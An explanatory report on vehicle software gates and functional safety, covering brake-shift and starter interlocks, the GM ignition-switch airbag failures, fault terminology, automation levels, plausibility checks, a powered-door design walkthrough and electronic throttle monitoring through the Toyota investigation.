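# Vehicle software that makes actions depend on sensor state: functional safety and AI-driven control

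## What it means to make a vehicle action depend on sensor state

Much of the software in a road vehicle carries out an action only if the vehicle's sensors detect the right conditions. For instance, a minibus opens its powered door only when it is stationary. Engineers design these checks, and the responses to a broken sensor or computer, within a discipline called functional safety. It aims to prevent unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems.

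One such check, familiar to most drivers, keeps a car with an automatic transmission in Park until the driver presses the brake. *Standard No. 114; Theft protection and rollaway prevention*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), has required this of new light vehicles in the US since September 2010. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the interlock is meant to stop a child who is alone in a car with the key from shifting out of Park.

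In this report, a gate is any check in software or hardware that lets an action happen only if stated conditions about the vehicle or its surroundings are met.

### The parts of a gate

In the Park example, the request is the driver's push on the selector. The sensed condition is the position of the brake pedal, which a switch detects. The decision rule is to release the selector if the pedal is down. The actuator is the lock that holds or releases the selector. If the request is refused, the selector stays locked, and the driver has to press the brake and try again.

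A sensor turns something physical, such as pedal position or wheel speed, into a signal, and an actuator turns a signal into a physical action. An electronic control unit, a small computer between them, runs the decision rule. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, similarly defines a system as a set of components that relates at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator, as quoted in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021). In *Safer and More Reliable Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (2017), an article from Volpe, a US government transport research centre, an engineer estimates that new cars have dozens of electronic systems. A single action may therefore depend on signals from several of them.

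Every part can be more complicated than it is at the gear selector. For example, the request need not be made by hand. When NHTSA had to apply the Park interlock to BMW's Park Assistant Plus, a parking feature, it began by pointing out that a manufacturer that builds such a feature into a new car must certify that the car still meets every applicable standard.

A system that blocks an action may need an override, too. Standard No. 114 also requires the selector to stay in Park when there is no key in the starting system, but it lets the manufacturer fit an override. If the override works without the key, either the steering or the car's ability to drive forward must stay locked, and the user must need a tool to operate the override or to remove an opaque cover over it. The obvious use is pushing a disabled car out of the road.

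### Allowing too much and blocking too much

A gate can fail by allowing an action it should block. If the brake switch sticks in the "pressed" position, the child in the parked car can move the selector out of Park without pressing the brake. This is the most obvious kind of failure, and it suggests the simple remedy of blocking the action whenever the sensor state is in doubt.

But a gate that makes an action depend on sensor state can also block the action when somebody needs it, and people die as a result. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors models of the 2000s, the airbags worked only with the ignition switch in the Run position. The switch turned too easily and could slip into Accessory or Off before the driver needed the airbag. GM's recall paper, which the U.S. House of Representatives published as *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014),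 covers 709,741 vehicles and 23 allegations that front airbags had failed to deploy in a crash. GM's engineers suspected that the weight of the keys and the driver's knee had turned the switch, and they noted that the cars had tended to run off the road or hit something small just before the main impact.

The switch really was out of Run, and the airbag logic worked as written. The failure to protect the occupants came from a bad switch and from the designers' choice to use the key's position to determine whether someone was driving the car. Presumably they wanted to prevent airbags from going off in a parked car.

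Slides published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) show that GM staff considered changing the rule to keep the airbag algorithm active for longer after the car left Run. They expected this to require modifying the software for power modes, fail-safe operation and diagnostics. Another obstacle was that the module that senses the front-seat occupant drew its power from the ignition line, so turning the key would shut it off even if the algorithm stayed active.

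Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran GM's compensation fund, attributed 124 deaths to the switch and paid another 275 people for injuries, CNNMoney (2015) reported. GM had acknowledged only 15 deaths when the U.S. Department of Justice announced criminal charges. The airbag gate cannot account for all the deaths and injuries, because the same slip of the switch also cut power steering and power brakes, according to the Department of Justice. Even so, the case shows that "when in doubt, block" fails as a general rule. The rule works at the gear selector because a car that stays in Park harms almost nobody. For an airbag, blocking is the dangerous outcome. For a powered door, the safe choice can change within seconds, because the door should stay shut at 80 km/h but open after a crash.

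### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish faults, errors and failures so that they know where in a chain of events they can still intervene. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and two co-authors, 2004) sets out the standard definitions. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a brake switch with its contacts stuck together. An error is an incorrect part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as the control unit holding the value "pedal pressed" when nobody is pressing the pedal. A failure is the event in which the system's service departs from correct service, which in this example happens when the gear selector unlocks without the brake being pressed.

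A fault does not always lead to a failure. While the driver is pressing the brake, the stuck switch gives the correct reading and the fault is dormant. The fault becomes active when the driver releases the pedal and the reading becomes false. Even then, nothing fails until somebody moves the selector. A car can therefore have a fault like this for a long time without anyone noticing, unless the software checks for it, for example with a plausibility check. This is a runtime test of whether a sensor value is possible in itself and consistent with other values. A brake pedal that still reads as pressed while the car accelerates through the gears is a fairly good sign of a fault.

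Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets an inadequate specification. The ISO 26262 definition that Stolte and colleagues quote is narrower and ties a failure to "a fault manifestation". That definition fits poorly when a healthy camera delivers a good image and the software draws the wrong conclusion from it. A separate standard, ISO 21448, later addressed such hazards.

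### Where a system goes when it breaks

Once a system detects a fault, it should enter a safe state, an operating mode without unreasonable risk. The Park gate can do this easily by keeping the selector locked. This is harder for the steering of a moving car, because switching it off carries about as much risk as any fault could.

This is the difference between fail-safe and fail-operational designs. A fail-safe system stops doing its job and settles into a condition that is safe. A fail-operational system carries on with the job. Engineers had used both terms for years without agreeing on them, and the safety standards left them undefined, so Stolte and colleagues proposed a scheme with some mathematics in it. For any combination of faults *f*, they give the system a value *o(f)*:

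- *o(f)* = 1 if it is in a safe state and still provides its function;
- *o(f)* = 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides its function;
- *o(f)* = −1 otherwise.

The system is fail-safe for *f* at 0 and fail-unsafe at −1. At 1, it is fail-operational if its available performance is at least nominal, meaning the performance expected without a fault. It is fail-degraded if its available performance is below nominal but still enough for safety.

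Their worked example is steer-by-wire, in which electronics alone control the steering angle and two electric motors, A and B, push the same steering rack. Suppose A develops a fault and drops to zero torque. Taken alone, A's behavior is fail-safe. If B can supply the full range of torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B covers only part of that range but the car can still drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. Without B, the same shutdown would leave the driver with no steering, so whether a component's state is safe depends on the rest of the system.

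Many authors also use "fail-operational" for the reduced case. This looser sense is useful for driving automation, since a car that reaches the hard shoulder on one motor has kept the function that mattered. Specifying *f* matters more than the choice of word, because a system is fail-operational only with respect to particular faults. A single combination of faults that the designers did not cover disproves a claim about the whole system. A buyer therefore learns very little from a supplier who calls a steering system fail-operational without naming the faults.

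### Who is driving

How much a car must keep doing after a fault depends on whether a person is there to take over. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a human drives, even if the car has automatic emergency braking or stability control, because these act only briefly. At Levels 1 and 2 a driver assistance system controls steering, speed or both, and the driver supervises throughout. From Level 3 upwards an automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, performs the whole driving task while it is active. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system can bring the car to a minimal risk condition (a stable state, usually a stop) by itself.

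Systems up to Level 4 work only within an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions they were designed for. One of SAE's examples is a feature for fully access-controlled freeways in low-speed traffic and fair weather. Level 5 has no such limits. Checking that the car is inside its domain before automated driving begins is itself a gate, and it is hard to build because a simple switch cannot detect fair weather.

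SAE International also describes how systems at different automation levels should respond when a part fails. If a camera failure stops a Level 1 steering feature from detecting lane markings, the feature shows a message and switches itself off, and the driver has to steer immediately. A Level 3 system with a failed radar prompts the user to take over and keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down. A Level 4 system that loses a computing module switches to a spare and reaches a minimal risk condition without human help. Switching off is a tolerable safe state when an attentive driver is behind the wheel, but not when the driver's seat is empty.

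Level 4 cars are already on the road, and *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation* (Božović, 2026) gives Waymo's as an example. However, BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series, and Mercedes-Benz will probably do the same in two of its models, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). Cost and weak demand are part of the reason, as is liability. The manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is active, whereas the driver remains responsible at Level 2.

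### Who makes the rules

ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), is voluntary, like ISO standards generally, but a supplier can hardly ignore it in practice. The standard includes requirements for dealings between customers and suppliers, so a carmaker can write it into a contract and specify the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), or grade of stringency, that a part must meet. SEMA, a US trade association for makers of aftermarket parts, also warns that a company whose product falls short of an industry standard may face product liability claims, and that NHTSA could judge the product unsafe. SEMA's example is a wheel, but a door controller would face much the same risks.

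Unlike ISO standards, UN vehicle regulations are legally binding in countries that apply them. There, an authority must approve a type of vehicle or system before the manufacturer can sell it, a procedure called type approval. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems, but even an approved system may not be used on a country's roads until that country brings the regulation into national law. S&P Global counts only a few countries that have done so, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic.

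The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which include the Park interlock, and must use "reasonable care" in doing so, according to NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026). NHTSA checks compliance afterwards through a testing programme it has run since 1968, and violations can cost a manufacturer up to $27,168 each. The American Automotive Policy Council, a carmakers' lobby, calls the UN system "verify-but-trust" and the American one "trust-but verify", and says many manufacturers find the American system stricter. But that system relies heavily on manufacturers' candour, and in the ignition-switch case GM admitted that it had failed to disclose a safety defect to NHTSA.

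### When one of the parts is an AI system

These definitions and rules developed around parts like the brake switch, which can stick open or closed. An engineer can list the ways the switch can fail and decide what the car should do about each.

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. One example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. If a car may pull away only when nobody is standing in front of it, the network's output takes the place of the pedal switch. The network can miss a person even when all the hardware is working correctly. ISO has begun to address such components in *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which covers trained models in vehicles and lists insufficient outputs as a source of risk alongside ordinary hardware errors.

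AI can also make the request that the gate checks. An agentic component is an AI system that chooses and calls vehicle functions itself to carry out a request or goal. For example, if a driver tells a voice assistant "I can't see a thing", the assistant chooses whether to send the gate a command for the headlights, the wipers or the demister, and it may choose badly. One crash has already involved a voice assistant and a car's headlights. A rule that checks only whether the pedal is down, or whether the car is standing still, doesn't check whether anybody wanted the action.

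A person requests a gear change with the selector, and a switch detects the state. What happens to a gate when an AI system makes the request or detects the state instead?

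## Interlocks and software preconditions, 1968 to the present

Cars had interlocks long before they had much software. The first US federal safety standards took effect in 1968, and one of them, Standard No. 102, requires a starter interlock. Under the current text on FindLaw, the engine starter must not work while an automatic transmission is in a forward or reverse drive position, since a car that starts in gear can lurch into someone.

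### Three gates in US law

Electronics complicated even the starter interlock, which is about as simple as a gate can be. In 1991 a design engineer at a maker of electronic shift controls asked NHTSA whether the rule concerned the transmission's gear or the shift lever's position. NHTSA answered that it concerned the lever's position, based on the standard's wording. With a mechanical linkage the two nearly always match, but an electronic lever only sends a request, so it can be in Park while the transmission is still in Drive. The standard now refers to the "transmission shift position."

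Stop-start systems, which switch the engine off at a red light and restart it in Drive, needed an exception. The standard lets the engine restart by itself in a forward gear once the driver has activated the propulsion system. But if the engine has stopped in a forward gear and the driver then selects Reverse, it may restart only with the brake applied. When software requests the start, braking in effect replaces the driver's own request as the sign that the driver is ready.

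In 1988 the California Highway Patrol reported that a school bus manufacturer was fitting a switch to bypass the starter interlock, and NHTSA agreed that such a bus would not meet the standard. NHTSA has also confirmed that no federal standard requires a starter interlock in cars with manual gearboxes, although they too can lurch when started.

Congress ordered the brake-to-shift interlock in Standard No. 114 much later, through the Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act, which became law in February 2008. Many major carmakers had already promised to fit the interlock by September 2010. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2010), the interlock must work in every key position in which the selector can leave Park. Otherwise a child who turned the key only to Accessory might be able to set the car rolling.

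A carmakers' association asked for an override that would release the selector without the brake in limited circumstances, noting that in some cars a flat battery leaves the selector stuck in Park even with the pedal down. NHTSA refused, partly because it found no sign that Congress wanted exceptions and partly because the association gave no figures on how many cars had this problem. The standard's existing override applies only when the key is out.

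The standard is more lenient about removing the key. Normally the key must not come out unless the selector is locked in Park, but the text in the eCFR lets manufacturers allow its removal after an electrical failure, such as a dead battery.

Standard No. 118 covers power windows, which can trap a child's head or arm against the frame. It relies mainly on the ignition key, since removing the key disables the windows. According to a letter from NHTSA, a window that closes without supervision from someone nearby must reverse if it meets an obstruction between 4 and 200 mm from the frame, before the squeezing force reaches 100 newtons (roughly the weight of a 10 kg load).

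A rule in the Federal Register (2006) sets a test for window switches. A tester presses a smooth hemisphere with a radius of 20 mm against the switch with a force of up to 135 newtons, much as a knee or an elbow might, and the window must not begin to close. Windows that reverse automatically are exempt.

An interlock that lets power windows work only with the key in the ignition uses the key as a weak proxy for a supervising adult. In a 2009 Federal Register proposal, NHTSA observed that window injuries typically happened to children left in a vehicle with the ignition on. The key signal was correct and the interlock worked as designed, but the adult had left. Automatic reversal would protect these children whether or not the key was in. NHTSA still decided against new reversal requirements in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Power-Operated Window, Partition, and Roof Panel Systems*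 (2011).

### Diagnostic requests and software updates

Software applies the same kind of gate to requests from other machines. ISO 14229 standardises the messages between a vehicle's control units and a diagnostic tester, the device a mechanic plugs in. For example, if the tester requests that the brake control unit run its pump while the car is moving faster than the unit's limit, the unit leaves the pump off and returns a negative response with the code for "vehicle speed too high". Another code means "shifter lever not in park".

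A mechanic can learn from these codes what to change, whereas a driver who pulls at a locked selector gets no explanation. The control unit can also return a much less helpful catch-all code, "conditions not correct". ISO 14229 defines the codes, and the manufacturer decides which conditions apply to each request.

UN Regulation 156 makes this kind of gate compulsory for software updates in countries that apply it. If an update could affect safety, the manufacturer must ensure by technical means that it runs only when the vehicle is in a state where it can run safely. The vehicle must also have enough power to finish the update. If driving during the update would be unsafe, the manufacturer must prevent that too. Unlike a starter interlock, which matters for a second or two, this gate has to hold until the update is complete.

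### Checking a value before relying on it

All these gates depend on sensor values, so a control unit needs a way to check whether a value is reliable. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that publishes a common software architecture for control units, surveys the usual methods in its *Explanation of Error Handling on Application Level* (2024). The guide mainly covers random faults, such as a failing sensor, and leaves design faults, including software bugs, to the development process.

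A control unit can apply range and rate checks to an incoming speed signal. A range check tests whether the value is possible, so a reading of 900 km/h fails. A rate check compares the value with the previous one, because a car's speed can change only so much in a given time. Both are simple if-statements, but setting their limits requires knowledge of the vehicle. Those limits can also become outdated, and AUTOSAR warns that undocumented or outdated checks left in production code are themselves a risk. The checks suit only quantities with physical limits. The output "no pedestrian ahead" passes any range check, which is one reason neural networks need different monitors.

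A value can pass both checks and still be wrong, so the software also compares it with other values. For example, it checks the speed signal against engine speed and gear ratio. If the engine turns at 2,000 revolutions per minute and the wheels turn once for every eight turns of the engine, the wheels make 250 revolutions per minute. With a radius of 0.3 m, they move the car at about 28 km/h. A speed signal of zero while the engine is driving the wheels therefore indicates a fault.

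When the speed and gear signals disagree, the speed sensor may have failed or the gear signal may be false. Each value looks valid by itself, and AUTOSAR acknowledges that comparing two valid-looking values does not show which one is wrong. Detecting the error may be enough for a gate, because it can stop relying on both values. A function such as stability control has a harder problem, because it needs the speed to keep working.

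With three or more values for the same quantity, software can use voting to take the majority and identify the wrong value, provided that at most one is wrong. AUTOSAR has no ready-made voting service, so developers have to write their own, and the extra sensors cost money. Carmakers accept these costs more readily for a function like the electronic throttle, which has three levels of monitoring, than for a door.

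After rejecting a value, the software may substitute another so that other calculations can continue. This keeps the car running, but it can make a gate allow an action it should block, because no single substitute is safe for every function that reads the signal. If zero replaces a missing speed, for example, the radio will work normally, but the door software will treat the vehicle as stationary. The initial value that AUTOSAR lets a developer set for use before any message arrives can cause the same problem.

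The remedy is a validity qualifier, a label attached to the value that marks it as measured, modelled, substituted or default. Each receiving function can then handle the value according to its label, but only if the software reads the label. AUTOSAR has no generic qualifier for this and recommends that applications define their own, for example by sending the value and the label together.

Restarting a control unit because of one corrupted message can leave the car less safe than the message did, so software uses error filtering to avoid reacting to every bad reading. Usually, a bad reading raises a counter and a good one lowers it, and the software treats the fault as permanent only when the counter reaches a threshold. If a check runs every 20 milliseconds and the threshold is ten, a persistent fault takes 0.2 seconds to confirm. During that time, the system still needs a rule for whether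 to act on the doubtful value.

Once a fault is confirmed, AUTOSAR's Function Inhibition Manager can withdraw permission from the functions that depend on the faulty part. Developers configure in advance which faults affect which functions. However, the module only signals that part of a component's software should not run, and the component has to comply. If the component itself is malfunctioning, AUTOSAR's alternative is for the operating system to terminate the whole application that contains it.

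### A powered door, step by step

The minibus door should open only when the selector is in Park and the speed is below 3 km/h. The figures that follow are illustrative, but anyone designing a real system has to answer the same questions.

Each condition can be true, false or unknown. It is unknown when the value has failed a plausibility check, carries a "substitute" label or has not arrived. The gate combines them as follows:

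- If both conditions are true, the result is true.
- If either condition is false, the result is false.
- In every other case, the result is unknown.

"Unknown" and "false" require different responses, although the door stays shut either way and treating them the same would make the design simpler. If the selector is in Drive, the driver can move it to Park, but if the speed is unknown, moving the selector won't help and the minibus needs a repair. The distinction matters even more after a crash.

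A speed reading can be out of date by the time the gate uses it. Suppose the selector signal reads Park, but the transmission has not locked and the minibus begins to roll down a 10 percent slope, the gradient in Standard No. 114's rollaway test. Ignoring friction, it gains about 3.5 km/h every second, so it can be moving faster than the limit one second after a reading of zero. If the gate rejects messages older than 0.2 seconds, the minibus can have gained at most 0.7 km/h since the reading.

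The speed condition can take this into account directly. It should count as true only if

*v* + *a* × *t* < 3 km/h,

where *v* is the last reading, *a* is the greatest plausible acceleration and *t* is the age of the message. A reading of 2.5 km/h that is 0.2 seconds old gives 3.2 km/h on the slope, so the door has to wait for a newer one.

A partly frozen control unit may keep sending the same old speed in new messages, so arrival time alone is not a reliable measure of a reading's age. The sender should attach a timestamp or sequence number when it takes the measurement. AUTOSAR's runtime environment marks a value as outdated once it exceeds a set age, and the door software can map that status to "unknown".

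A wheel-speed sensor detects teeth passing on a ring that turns with the wheel. It reads zero when no teeth pass, which can happen for several reasons.

| Situation | Wheel-speed readings | Further evidence | "Below 3 km/h" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minibus standing still | All fall smoothly to zero | Sensors pass their electrical tests | True |
| One dead sensor | One reads zero, the others do not | Engine speed and gear agree with the other wheels | Unknown until the software has excluded the dead sensor |
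| Wheels locked on ice | All fall to zero almost at once | The drop is too fast for a real stop | Unknown |

Voting fails in the ice case because all four sensors work correctly and agree on a number that does not describe the vehicle's motion. A rate check catches the error, because falling from 40 km/h to zero in 0.2 seconds would take a deceleration of more than five times gravity, which no tyre can produce. But the software has to store that result. On ice, a vehicle that slows by 1 metre per second every second needs about 11 seconds to stop from 40 km/h. If the software compares only the latest two readings, both will soon be zero, and it will report a standstill while the minibus is still sliding. It should keep treating the speed as unknown until enough time has passed for the vehicle to stop, or until another source, such as satellite positioning, confirms that it has.

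The Park condition should protect the passengers while the driver brakes on ice with the selector in Drive. But many electronic selectors accept Park only at very low speed, and they may get that speed from the same wheel sensors, so the two conditions may not be independent. A driver who presses Park during the slide could then make both appear true at once.

When the sensor state is unknown in ordinary service, the software should keep the door shut and show the driver the reason. This usually means a short wait. If a sensor has failed permanently, the passengers still have to get out, so the driver needs a deliberate way to release the door after looking outside to check that the minibus has stopped.

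The gate also has to keep checking after the door starts to move. If the speed becomes unknown while the door is half open, closing it could trap somebody. The best response is probably to stop the door, sound a warning and keep the minibus from pulling away.

After a crash, the original rule can keep people inside a burning vehicle. The selector is probably still in Drive, the driver may be unconscious, and the impact may have cut the sensor wires. Requiring Park is a bad choice for much the same reason that requiring the Run position was a bad choice for the Cobalt's airbags. In both cases, the control is likely to be in the wrong position during a crash.

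A separate rule for crashes could drop Park and reverse the treatment of "unknown":

- In normal operation, open if Park is true and "below 3 km/h" is true.
- After a crash signal, open if "below 3 km/h" is not false.

A false crash signal at 80 km/h would not open the door if the speed signal worked, because the speed condition would not be met. The door would open on the move only if the speed signal were also lost. Designers could reduce that risk by requiring a second sign of a crash, or by waiting a few seconds so that a vehicle still sliding after the impact has time to stop.

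The new rule still fails in some crashes. If the minibus has rolled over and its wheels are spinning in the air, the measured speed is well above 3 km/h and the door stays shut. If the battery has failed, the motor cannot move the door even when the rule allows it to open. Occupants therefore need a mechanical release that works without power, bypasses the software check, and can be found in the dark.

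### Gates that assume a driver

In nearly all these examples, a person is at the controls. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) acknowledges that the federal standards have historically assumed a human driver. The agency had 81 of them reviewed to find where that assumption would obstruct vehicles with automated driving systems, and published the results in four volumes. The obstacles include requirements that mention a driver and tests that depend on human actions.

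The first volume of *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (Blanco, Chaka and colleagues, 2020) examined twelve standards, including the ones on starters, Park and power windows. It looked for options that would let a vehicle without manual controls show that it complies. For example, a tester cannot follow the steps of the rollaway test in Standard No. 114 in a vehicle with no pedals and no selector. The tester must drive up a slope, stop with the service brakes, move the selector to Park, release the brakes and check that the vehicle has moved no more than 150 mm.

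The brake-to-shift interlock is itself a barrier to robotaxis built without manual controls, because they have no brake pedal to depress. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NHTSA Asks for Comments on Automated Driving Rule* lists "Depressing the brake pedal" under Standard No. 114 in a table of obstacles.

NHTSA has begun to change the standards one by one. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists proposals on shift positions, defrosting, wipers, tyre placards and brakes, but none on Standard No. 114. That standard's interlock text had not changed as of August 2026.

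In *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA proposes dropping only the requirement to display the shift position, and only for vehicles without manual driving controls. It argues that the display exists to prevent driver mistakes and that in these vehicles the automated system does the shifting. The starter interlock requirement would stay. Automated vehicles with a steering wheel and pedals would still have to meet every existing requirement.

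According to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the proposed standards would no longer require a brake pedal in vehicles without manual controls. An electronic command from the automated system would replace the pedal, and testers would measure stopping distance from the moment the system transmits that command. The required stopping distances would not change. The command would have to come from onboard equipment, so a vehicle that could brake only on outside instructions would not qualify.

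NHTSA could rewrite the Park interlock along the same lines, so that the transmission leaves Park only after the automated system has applied the brakes. That would stop the vehicle from rolling. But an electronic brake command, unlike a foot on the pedal, is no evidence that someone big enough to reach the pedal is in the driver's seat and wants to go. This difference may not matter in a vehicle with no gear selector for a child to move, but it does matter if the child can start a trip by touchscreen or voice.

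## Electronic throttles and the Toyota investigations, 1990s to 2019

Carmakers removed the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the engine long before NHTSA proposed to let an electronic command replace the brake pedal. In older cars, the pedal pulled a cable that opened the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. A spring closed it again. In a car with an electronic throttle, sensors measure the pedal's position, a control unit calculates how much power to deliver, and a motor moves the valve.

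*Electronic Throttle Control* (Mauser and Thurner, 1999), a study for the supplier Siemens, explains why carmakers adopted electronic throttles. The control unit could match air, fuel and ignition at every moment, which cut fuel consumption and emissions. Cruise control also became easier to add.

Electronic control added a way for a throttle to fail. In a mechanical throttle, a cable can come loose or a spring can break, so since the 1970s Standard No. 124 has required the throttle to return to idle when the driver releases the pedal, even if one part of the linkage has disconnected. An electronic throttle can lose a connection too, but its control unit can also open the valve when nobody is touching the pedal, because a number in its memory is wrong.

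### Three levels of software

Whiteberry's *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), an engineer's blog, reports that Audi, BMW, Porsche, VW and Daimler found they monitored engine control in nearly the same way and agreed on a common concept that suppliers could also use. The concept, called E-Gas, dates from the 1990s and divides the work into three levels. Two Bosch patents from that decade show how these levels can work.

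Level 1 runs the engine. It reads the pedal, adds any requests from functions such as cruise control, and sets the air, fuel and ignition to produce the requested torque (turning force). It also checks its own sensors and actuators.

Level 2 checks the torque by a simpler route. In *Method and device for controlling a vehicle drive unit*, one of the Bosch patents, the software takes the pedal position and engine speed and looks up the most torque the driver could be asking for. It then estimates the torque the engine is really producing from the engine's load, speed and ignition timing. The result counts as a fault if

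*M*<sub>actual</sub> > *M*<sub>permissible</sub>.

A fault counter filters out brief excesses before the software reports a fault. The check doesn't detect an engine that produces too little torque. It is also weaker under cruise control, when the car accelerates without the driver pressing the pedal. A limit based on the pedal would trip at once, so the software uses a fixed maximum instead, which is the loosest limit it applies.

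A simplified calculation never matches the full one exactly, so the monitor that compares them needs a tolerance. *Mitigating unintended acceleration deceleration hazards* (2023), a paper on electric trucks, derives this tolerance from simulations. Let *d* be the largest difference between the two calculations in a healthy truck, and *h* the error at which the truck begins to accelerate or slow down dangerously. The tolerance *T* must satisfy *d* < *T* < *h*. If *T* is below *d*, the monitor stops healthy trucks, and if it is above *h*, the monitor reacts too late. If the simplified calculation is so crude that *d* exceeds *h*, no tolerance works and the engineers need a more accurate calculation.

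Level 3 tests the processor. The other Bosch patent, Bederna and Zeller's *Method and arrangement for controlling the drive unit of a vehicle*, runs all three levels on one microcomputer and adds a separate watchdog chip, which sends the microcomputer a randomly chosen question. To answer it, the microcomputer must run particular parts of the monitoring software, each of which changes one counter when it starts and another when it ends. If the processor skips a step, the totals are wrong, and the watchdog can then reset the microcomputer and switch off the output stage, the circuit that powers the throttle motor.

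A correct answer proves that the steps ran, but not that the arithmetic inside them was right. *Method and device for controlling a vehicle drive unit* describes a way to check the arithmetic with test data. At intervals, the watchdog makes level 2 calculate with false readings that imply far too much torque. The fault counter should then climb, and if it doesn't, the monitor is broken.

The E-Gas guidelines, as listed in the blog post *EGAS Architecture Concept*, also require a test of the shutoff path in every driving cycle. Without this test, a failed cut-off switch could go undetected until it was needed. The guidelines call for graded reactions and permit stopping the engine only when no other controllable reaction is left.

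### One faulty pedal signal

If the driver has lifted their foot but one of the two pedal sensors reads "half pressed", Level 1 detects that the sensors disagree. Under the E-Gas guidelines, it first treats the signal as an assumed defect, then as a confirmed one if the disagreement lasts long enough. It then limits the engine to a reduced-power "limp home" mode, which should be enough to handle most pedal faults.

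Now suppose a memory fault makes level 1 use the bad reading anyway, so the engine produces 150 newton metres. In Bederna and Zeller's design, level 2 uses one of the pedal sensors as a safety sensor. If that sensor is the healthy one, it indicates a released pedal, for which the limit might be 20 newton metres. Bosch's check runs every few milliseconds, and the counter needs perhaps two or three runs to reach its maximum. If the check runs every 10 milliseconds, level 2 cuts the power to the throttle after about 30 milliseconds.

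If the processor is damaged, level 2 may also miscalculate the limit, for example as 200 newton metres, and fail to detect the fault, so the watchdog has to catch it. In Bosch's example, the watchdog sends its test every 200 milliseconds, but only in suitable conditions, such as when the pedal is released or steady. If it gets no response, it extends the test slightly in case cruise control has interfered. The whole process takes roughly a quarter of a second, in which a car accelerating at 3 metres per second squared gains less than 3 km/h.

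Whether a quarter of a second is fast enough depends on the hazard. *Functional Safety Analysis and Embedded Safety Mechanisms Implementation* (Gravagnone, 2025) gives the ISO 26262 rule that detecting a fault and reacting to it must together take less time than the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time from the fault to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. With the same acceleration, a stationary car reaches a pedestrian one metre ahead in about 0.8 seconds. That leaves around half a second for the engine to lose power and the car to stop.

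In one more case, both pedal signals falsely read "half pressed", and the car accelerates without any check failing. Level 1 detects no fault because the two sensors agree, level 2 calculates a high limit from the same false position, and the watchdog gets correct answers because the processor is working properly.

### What the levels share

Two sensors can give wrong readings together if their signals pass through a shared part. Mauser and Thurner identified one such part, the analogue-to-digital converter, which turns the sensors' voltages into numbers. A fault in a shared converter, most likely in its reference voltage, can falsify both readings.

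They compared four designs, using a model with 40 components and 72 failure modes. Much less than 1 percent of single faults led to a runaway, meaning unwanted high engine power. Only the design with two processors, each with its own converter, ruled out the converter fault. They still judged one single-converter design safe enough, because regular tests find most converter faults.

Most of the remaining runaway risk came from outside the throttle system. Other control units, such as the transmission's, can request torque over the car's network, and the throttle controller cannot detect that a well-formed request is wrong. Mauser and Thurner concluded that these signals, many of which exist for comfort, must be treated as safety-critical. The E-Gas guidelines make the sender responsible for the content of its request, while the engine controller checks that the message is intact and up to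 date.

The study assumed the software was correct, so its figures leave out programming errors. In the Toyota case, software became the main point of dispute.

### NASA's study of Toyota's throttle

In August 2009 a Lexus ES350 on loan from a dealer ran off the end of a highway near San Diego at very high speed, killing four people. The driver was a California Highway Patrol officer with 19 years of service. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2012), investigators found evidence that stacked floor mats had trapped the accelerator pedal, and heat damage showed that the driver had been braking for a long time.

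Many owners had complained of unintended acceleration that floor mats could not explain, and people suspected the electronics. In 2010 NHTSA asked NASA engineers whether the throttle system that Toyota had introduced in the 2002 Camry could be the cause. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) draws on several kinds of evidence of unequal strength.

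The complaints are the weakest evidence. Of about 427,000 complaints to NHTSA between 2000 and 2010, reviewers classed 9,698 as unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those concerned Toyotas. NASA found that complaints didn't consistently rise when models switched to electronic throttles, but did rise when the subject was in the news. *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (Kane, Liberman and colleagues, 2011), a reply from the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, cites an analysis that found the opposite. In that analysis, owners of Camrys with electronic throttles complained at much higher rates than owners of Camrys without them before any news reports. Complaints can show where to look, but they can't settle what happened, because a driver pressing the wrong pedal and a driver with a faulty throttle may describe the same experience.

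The hardware tests were more informative. The team bought six cars from people who had complained, and simulated faults in them and on test benches. Over half the complaints described a large throttle opening, which NASA put at more than 25 degrees. Most of the throttle faults it considered opened the throttle far less. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* reports in an appendix that extra resistance in the supply to the throttle sensors opens the throttle by at most 3 degrees. The team did not investigate shorts to random signals in the car's wiring.

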